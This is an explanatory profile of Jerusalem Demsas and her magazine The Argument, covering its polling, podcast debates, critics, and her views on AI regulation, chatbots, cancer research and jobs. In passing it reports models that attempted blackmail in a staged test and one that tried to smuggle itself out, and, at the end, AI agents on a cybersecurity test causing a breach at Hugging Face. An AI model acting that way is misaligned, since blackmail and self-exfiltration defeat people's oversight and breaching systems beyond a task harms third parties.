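Jain, a machine-learning engineer who founded the election analysis firm Split Ticket, says he and Demsas both worried that interest groups dominated polling on policy issues. A group that wants a particular answer can word its questions to get it, or leave out results it dislikes. In response, the magazine made it a rule to have experts from across the political spectrum review its questions, to publish everything it asks, and to approach the subject of each survey from several angles. It ran 11 national surveys in its first year.

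The rules have limits. The reviewers' names appear on each poll, but the magazine decides the final wording, according to the launch note. The editors publish every answer, so they can't hide an awkward result, but they still choose what to ask about.

A November 2025 survey shows the value of asking about an issue from several angles. Respondents mostly said immigration had a good effect or no effect on their community's culture and economy, but they were negative about its effect on crime and public safety. Yet they did not, on the whole, believe that immigrants commit crimes at higher rates. Demsas suggested to Garcia that people trust the immigrants they meet but fear that poor vetting lets in a few dangerous ones. She concluded that Democrats should fix the vetting, and that they had misread the public if they thought they had to turn against immigration to win. The poll shows that people's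 fears about crime do not depend on believing that immigrants commit more of it. Her explanation is plausible, but it is her own interpretation.

Jain had expected voters to hold school closures and lockdowns against the Democrats, but respondents rated Joe Biden and his party higher on the pandemic than Trump and the Republicans. Other results were less comfortable for liberals. About 45 percent of voters said public health experts often hide or distort information for political reasons.

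The magazine's commentary on its polls is less neutral than the poll questions. Democrats led by 9 points for Congress in a poll of 1,549 registered voters in late October 2026. Demsas (2026), in *The 4 biggest surprises from our new poll of American voters*, introduced the poll by saying Republicans had "completely debased themselves" in voters' eyes. She also reported that voters thought Democratic leaders listened most to lobbyists and interest groups. Only 24 percent thought Democratic leaders listened to "people like me", compared with 17 percent for Republican leaders.

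### From interviews to a weekly debate

The magazine's podcast started in autumn 2025 with Demsas interviewing Thompson and his co-author Ezra Klein on stage, joined by Yglesias. Podfriend's *The Argument*, a directory page with the show's own summaries, lists her later guests. In February 2026 she and the conservative columnist Ross Douthat debated whether faster growth could steady democracy, or whether the deeper problems were cultural and spiritual. She also discussed whether children have rights with the political theorist Rita Koganzon. Koganzon said adult rights have to begin at a fixed age, because a state that judged maturity case by case could abuse that power. Demsas agreed that liberals have no fully consistent theory of childhood but doubted that "no rights" was the best answer.

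On 9 April 2026 the podcast became a weekly debate in which either Demsas or Yglesias defends a position and the other argues against it. Many episodes end with a discussion of a piece of research, much as *The Weeds* did. The hosts are friends and share many views, but some of their disagreements are large. Yglesias wanted to end asylum, calling the system set up after the Second World War unworkable and politically untenable. Demsas, who came to America as the child of an asylum seeker, opposed him. She also wanted Americans to be able to buy cheap Chinese electric cars, while he was more cautious about the effect on American industry.

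Demsas and Yglesias had closer views in the first of these episodes, on affirmative action. Demsas said Harvard had been "racist to Asians" in how it practised the policy, and Yglesias objected to judging applicants by racial category at all. In the new format, Demsas has to defend her views every week, but usually against another liberal.

### What its critics get right

The earliest attack came seven weeks before the launch, when Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, called The Argument a factional publication that would enforce "centrist orthodoxy". He said that he had spent months challenging Klein, Thompson or any other abundance advocate to debate him, and that nobody had accepted. He asked whether they had debated any environmentalists about fracking or speeding up power for data centres.

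Demsas rejects the word "centrist". In her interview with Prospect she called liberalism "an extremely radical proposition", because it means believing that Trump supporters, leftists and people of every religion and nationality should live together and are better off doing so. This is a good answer about principle, but Hauser was talking about policy, and someone can believe in radical coexistence and still want only modest changes to taxes or health care. Some of the magazine's well-wishers also used the label, including WelcomeStack, a political newsletter that greeted the launch as "Big news for the centrist ecosystem".

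Judging by its output, the magazine is better described as "factional" than as an "orthodoxy". Its editor and many of its writers belong to one camp in the Democrats' internal dispute. But on a weekly podcast, Demsas disagrees with one of the magazine's best-known columnists about asylum and tariffs, which a magazine enforcing a strict line would be unlikely to arrange. She also argues against the retreat on immigration that many centrist politicians favour.

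Hauser's complaint about debate is partly right. Demsas does seek out opponents, including Douthat, but none of the podcast's guests between late January and early June 2026 came on as a left-wing critic of abundance. In an episode about the collapse of Spirit Airlines, the two hosts criticised progressive opponents of monopoly with none there to reply.

Hauser's press release names no donors, but Jacob Silverman criticized the magazine's backers in The Nation four days after the launch. In *A Losing "Argument"*, Silverman (2025) described them as "billionaires and the rationalist thinkers who love them" and suggested that left-wing demands such as redistribution might look illiberal to people whose pay depended on the very rich. He saw the magazine as the latest product of an old alliance between neoliberalism (a faith in markets and free trade) and Washington political journalism.

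The backers' wealth and the staff's background at Vox, Semafor and The Atlantic are documented. Silverman gives no example of an investor shaping an article, though he could hardly have had one in the magazine's first week. Demsas favours freer trade and fewer restrictions on building, which fits part of his description, but the rest of her record fits it less well. She called for rent stabilisation and lawyers for tenants before she had any investors, and she counts welfare provision as part of liberalism. The magazine also gives a regular column to Bruenig, who is well to the left of the abundance camp.

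Silverman also asked whether the magazine would just repackage Democratic Party orthodoxy. He notes that Demsas's launch video criticised President Biden for his tariffs on Chinese goods, which suggests that it would not. He proposed harder tests of its independence: breaking with the party over Gaza, or calling for the abolition of the Department of Homeland Security. Those would also test whether the magazine agreed with the left.

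Silverman's accusation of false equivalence was stronger. Demsas's opening essay listed tariffs, localism, hostility to immigration and "plain NIMBYism" among the post-liberal ideas that had spread from the far left to the centre-left. Silverman answered that none of this compares with what the right was doing in power. Demsas had conceded that the hostility on the left was "less coordinated", but she still used the same name for both. In UnHerd's review, Ahmari made a similar objection from a very different perspective. He pointed out that Alexander Hamilton supported tariffs and that prominent liberals have worried about immigration, and he concluded that Demsas calls anything post-liberal if it departs from the neoliberal consensus of a decade ago.

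Demsas could reply that zoning codes and tariffs both coerce people, since zoning limits where they can live and tariffs make them pay more for what they want to buy. But nearly every law coerces somebody, including the taxes that pay for the welfare state she supports. Her definition works well against people who would deny their neighbours equal rights, but less well against a senator who wants a tariff, because the senator may be wrong about trade and still be a liberal.

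## What has she said about artificial intelligence?

Demsas has mostly discussed AI on The Argument's podcast, twice with Kelsey Piper, the magazine's AI reporter. Demsas is less convinced than Piper that AI could wipe out humanity. She has said more about who gains from the technology, who will control it, and how far a liberal government may restrict it.

### Silicon Valley and the people without a stake

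On 17 November 2025, Demsas interviewed Jasmine Sun, a former tech worker who now writes about the industry, about why parts of Silicon Valley had warmed to Donald Trump. According to Podfriend's summary, Sun said that some founders felt betrayed by the Biden administration, and that its crackdown on cryptocurrency, revolts by their employees and arguments over AI safety pushed them to the right. Sun also discussed "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible.

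Demsas and Sun had both attended the Progress Conference that October, and they discussed the populist backlash to AI and the widening gap in values between tech elites and everyone else. Demsas had already written about why people resist new technology, in *Creative destruction is a miracle. It's also a political problem*, an October 2025 essay for The Argument about that year's Nobel Prize in economics. She argued that growth improves life on average but that someone always loses, like the taxi drivers whose medallions lost their value when Uber arrived. She noted that the Luddites, though now mocked, really were crushed. Because the changes of the next century may dwarf those of the Industrial Revolution, she argued, supporters of growth need an answer for people who "do not have a stake in OpenAI or Google".

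This came out of her housing work, where she learned how many people fear change. In the essay, she agreed with residents that new buildings bring upheaval, but argued that they are wrong to think blocking construction will keep things as they are. If people resist AI for similar reasons, founders who treat regulation as persecution are badly placed to reassure them.

### Which rules she would accept

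In January 2026, Demsas asked Piper why governments were writing rules for AI so much more slowly than companies were deploying it. Piper blamed competition with other countries, a sense that the technology is inevitable, and a conservative party terrified of regulation. The episode's summary mentions models that attempted blackmail and one that tried to smuggle itself to North Korea. The best-known blackmail case came from a test staged by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so it is evidence of what a model might do, but nobody was blackmailed.

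Demsas gave her fullest account of how she would regulate technology in her November 2025 interview with The New Bazaar, which was mainly about social media. She compared social media to alcohol, which is harmless to most people but ruinous for some. She was among those it had harmed. A friend showed her TikTok in the first week of the 2020 lockdown, and she took years to stop using it, eventually needing a phone without apps. She was still reluctant to restrict adults, because other people have found friends, customers and a living on the same apps.

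She was much more willing to regulate on behalf of children. For adults she preferred public information campaigns and changes to product design. Companies could stop making the algorithmic feed the first thing a user sees, or replace endless scrolling with pages that people click through. She was open to using either law or cultural pressure to bring about these changes. Her interviewer, Cardiff Garcia, was less patient, and pointed out that the culture took generations to turn against cigarettes and that people died in the meantime.

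Demsas found AI harder. Children who are now five or six may be able to learn everything they need without ever reading a book. She would not let her own child grow up that way, which she took as a sign that she thinks it is bad. But she could not justify the government forbidding another family to have an Alexa at home.

Changing a default setting helps when a product mainly harms the person using it, but it does little about the dangers Piper described, where a model might harm people who never chose to use it. Demsas's principles allow tougher rules in those cases. She told Garcia that the problem begins when a product has "massive negative externalities", meaning large harms to other people. Online anonymity raises a similar problem, since the harm from an anonymous user's freedom falls on the people they target. In April 2026, Demsas and Yglesias debated whether to ban online anonymity.

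### Grok and shared facts

Demsas's most developed essay on AI is *Are you there Grok?*, published in The Argument on 6 May 2026. In it, she wrote that she had come to suspect AI would make it easier for people to agree on facts, though she had first expected it to make this harder, as social media and faked photographs had. Every day, users of X ask Grok, the site's chatbot, whether a post is true, and people on opposing sides get their answers from the same machine.

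Demsas compared AI to the printing press, which people at the time expected to take control of the written word away from the authorities. The press helped Martin Luther defy the Pope, but it also spread a standard London English at the expense of other varieties and made possible the paperwork that modern states depend on. Social media let anyone produce information cheaply. Demsas argues that AI reverses this, because only the largest companies and states can afford to train a leading model. Those companies hire from the same few thousand researchers and use much of the same training text, which draws heavily on newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals. She thinks chatbots' mistakes tend to be muddled versions of the mainstream view rather than conspiracy theories.

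There is good evidence that people use chatbots this way. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025. That is roughly 7,000 a day, but only 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Demsas cites a study from early 2026 in which the share of Google searches that ended without a click rose from 54 to 72 percent when an AI summary appeared.

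Her evidence that chatbots' answers will stay liberal is weaker. She argues that it is hard to move a model away from the views in the books and newspapers it was trained on, and that Elon Musk has had little success with Grok. Within days of his company telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, it was praising Hitler, and the company had to backtrack. Demsas rightly counts this as a failure for Musk, but it also shows how quickly one owner can change what a chatbot tells its users. She also cites a New York Times analysis that found Grok had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions.

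Even when Grok's answers are good, it may draw people away from Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how many people would have taken part in Community Notes if Grok had never launched. In the three months after the launch, fewer people than projected requested, wrote or rated notes. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but did not claim that Grok caused it. If it did, a company's chatbot is replacing a check that users ran themselves. That would fit Demsas's view that AI centralises information, and would make the question of who will control it, which she leaves open, more pressing.

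She added that a shared reality need not be a true one, and that the printing press was followed by centuries of religious war.

She is also hopeful about what chatbots will do to public argument. In *Who is arguing for?*, published in The Argument, she answered the journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had worried about people using AI to argue. She agreed that good writing is no longer a sign of good thinking, and that people will use chatbots to make "vacuous drivel" sound good. But she argued that once everyone's case sounds polished, undecided readers will have to judge the arguments themselves.

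Several readers of The Argument objected. One said that chatbots are much better at smooth prose than at analysis, which makes flaws harder to spot. Demsas replied that she was "way more optimistic on AI's analytical rigor". Another reader said that people decide what is worth reading before they read it, and that they used to rely partly on the quality of the writing. Better models will not restore that signal, and opinion journalists may not notice its loss because reading arguments is their job.

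### The cancer debate

The debate with Piper took place at The Argument's first event in San Francisco, before an audience that included researchers and investors. The marquee read "Can AI Cure Cancer?" Demsas took the optimistic side, according to her account, *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), published on 4 June. After reporting on the subject, she had become "cautiously optimistic" that AI could help scientists make large advances against cancer. She was surprised that Piper was sceptical, because Piper expects AI to transform the world.

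Demsas chose cancer because she wanted to know what could justify the risks of AI. Even leaving extinction aside, she thinks AI threatens jobs, schools and "the very core of what it means to be human" more than any earlier technology has. If the risks are as great as the people building AI believe, she thinks the rewards should be large enough to justify them. Piper thought this standard was too high. She had seen a billboard for cloud infrastructure balancing, and argued that such a service is good even though it will never cure cancer, because the world improves through many small things.

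The two of them also had to settle what a cure is. It could mean that the cancer can never return, but epidemiologists often use a looser standard, under which a group of patients is cured if after five years its survival is indistinguishable from everyone else's. People who promise that AI will cure cancer mean very different things by "cure."

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means research tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and so helps chemists design drugs that bind to them. Demsas centred her own case on screening, since AI is good at matching patterns and finding a tumour on a scan is largely pattern matching. Nearly everyone with localised breast cancer survives at least five years, but only about a third do once the cancer has spread. If AI caught many more cancers early, she argued, we would be well on the way to a cure in the epidemiologists'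 sense.

Those survival figures exaggerate what screening can do. Suppose a woman will die of her cancer at 70 whatever her doctors try. If they find it when she is 68, she counts as a death within five years, but if they find it when she is 64, she counts as a survivor, though she hasn't lived any longer. A better test is whether screening reduces the number of missed cancers. Demsas's episode notes cite the MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, in which 12 percent fewer cancers came to light between screenings. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the difference between a third of patients surviving and nearly all of them surviving.

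AI that reads scans also can't help people who never get scanned. In 2021, about a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or colorectal cancer. (Piper reversed this on stage, and the magazine corrected it.) The notes also cite hepatitis C, which existing drugs cure in 95 percent of the patients who take them, though two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment.

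Greg Brockman of OpenAI had promoted a different kind of example, a man who used ChatGPT to help him get a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. Demsas wrote that the chatbot helped the owner find the people, machines and techniques that extended the dog's life, but that it neither made the drug nor cured the dog. One dog's case is weak evidence about whether the vaccine works. It is better evidence that a determined amateur can now find the right experts, though their time is still limited.

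Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the most ambitious version. In Demsas's account, he is relying on recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better one until the result, the "God" of her title, can solve everything.

Piper mainly argued that language models are good at tasks whose results someone can check, and that cancer research is full of tasks where nobody can. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos reported security flaws in Firefox, engineers could test whether each flaw was real and then fix it. But a biologist with a promising molecule may wait years to learn whether it helps patients. Piper expects progress against cancer to continue at about the rate of the last 40 years, according to Slow Boring, Yglesias's newsletter.

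The facts about proteins mostly support Piper. About 85 percent of proteins have nowhere for a drug to act, and researchers have spent decades trying to target two of the most important in cancer, c-Myc and p53. Knowing a protein's shape doesn't remove that obstacle. But Piper's argument is about language models, and it is weaker against Demsas's case for screening, where doctors can check the software's reading against a biopsy. Demsas could also point out that laboratories spend around 40 percent of their effort on operations rather than science, and that AI can take over this operational work without any new insight into biology.

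Demsas's case therefore doesn't require a godlike system. She asked whether we would want to live alongside an AI powerful enough to cure cancer, and she leaves the question open in her written account. Piper answered, in Slow Boring's paraphrase, that if you asked Claude to build God to cure cancer, the plan might involve an AI so powerful that Claude would advise against it. The newsletter jokes that the optimist would at least win the debate in that scenario.

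This changes the trade-off Demsas started with. AlphaFold and software that reads mammograms carry little of the danger she and Piper were discussing, and neither requires a self-improving system. The additional cures that only such a system could deliver would have to justify its risks, and there is the least evidence for those cures.

### Will there be time to adapt?

On 23 July 2026, Demsas and Yglesias debated AI's effect on jobs with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. According to The Argument's *Why AI might not replace us after all*, Yglesias expected a "white-collar wipeout", while Demsas and Lee thought there was enough time to adapt.

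One reason to doubt that AI will wipe out jobs is that a job consists of many tasks, and AI may do some of them well and others badly. The three also discussed the O-ring theory, which explains why the remaining tasks can matter so much: in some kinds of work, one bad part ruins the whole. The economist Michael Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

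Suppose a job has five tasks, and the work is usable only if all five go right. Someone who gets each task right 90 percent of the time produces usable work 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If AI does four of the tasks with 99 percent accuracy and the worker does the fifth, the usable share rises to 86 percent. Improving from 80 to 90 percent on the fifth task then adds 9.6 percentage points to the usable share, up from 6.6 without AI, so an employer should be willing to pay more for someone good at it.

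With the same numbers, Yglesias could be right if AI learns to do the fifth task with 99 percent accuracy too. The usable share would then reach 95 percent, and keeping the worker would only add mistakes. Jobs can disappear even before that. If the tasks took equal time, a worker who now does only one of them can handle five times as many cases, so the firm will need all its staff only if customers want five times as much work.

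Lee answered that it depends on the timescale. Demsas noted in her Creative destruction essay that almost 2 million Americans lose their jobs every month even when the economy is doing well, or about 24 million a year. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs, it would add about 2 percent to that yearly total if the losses were spread over 20 years, or about 20 percent if they took two. Even the slower losses could hurt workers more than ordinary layoffs do, because a laid-off bookkeeper can usually look for another bookkeeping job, unless AI is eliminating those too.

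The three also discussed customers who prefer a human, using chess and Starbucks as examples, and laws that protect jobs from machines. New Jersey, for instance, has long required attendants to pump drivers' gas. They also returned to Yglesias's old recommendation to run a hotter economy, with enough spending that employers have to compete for workers. That can keep the total number of jobs up, but it doesn't restore the value of a redundant lawyer's training.

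The best evidence they discussed was the "canaries in the coal mine" study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Its first version, from August 2025, used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. An update published a month after the debate, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), put employment in this group 19 percent below that of their peers. As its title indicates, it did not find job losses across the economy, which so far fits Demsas and Lee's view of the pace of change. But the gap has grown, and young people who can't get a first job have less time to adapt than the average suggests.

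Someone also has to pay for adaptation. In her October essay, Demsas rejected growing first and sharing later, because by then the winners will believe the gains belong to them. "You have to redistribute as you grow," she wrote. She agreed with her columnist Matt Bruenig that the abundance movement would be wrong to set aside the welfare state. Redistribution becomes even more urgent if Yglesias is right about the speed.

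### What voters fear and what they vote on

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters about AI between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly 25 percent said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

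"Don't care" is too strong, because someone can worry about AI and still rank the cost of living and health care above it. The figures also imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the few who ranked it highly must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs discussed the results with Demsas. They thought the danger would seem theoretical to people until they saw effects in their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue important to the public.

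Voters said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if AI caused widespread harm. Demsas doubted that this meant much yet, because people had not thought the policy through. Public opinion on AI, she said, "is literally happening in real time". She asked whether voters had $15,000 or $50,000 a year in mind. The smaller payment would cost about $4 trillion a year for some 260 million American adults, and the larger would cost $13 trillion, nearly twice what the federal government now spends.

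By September, something like the crisis Yank-Jacobs feared had brought the subject into the news. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) wrote that he "didn't think much of it" when Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned over the risk of human extinction. The resignation became a huge national story because it followed a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) had traced the breach to OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. Yglesias, who had hosted Piper on *The Weeds* in 2021 to make the case for caring about AI safety, thought he had misjudged the story's news value because he knew the subject too well.
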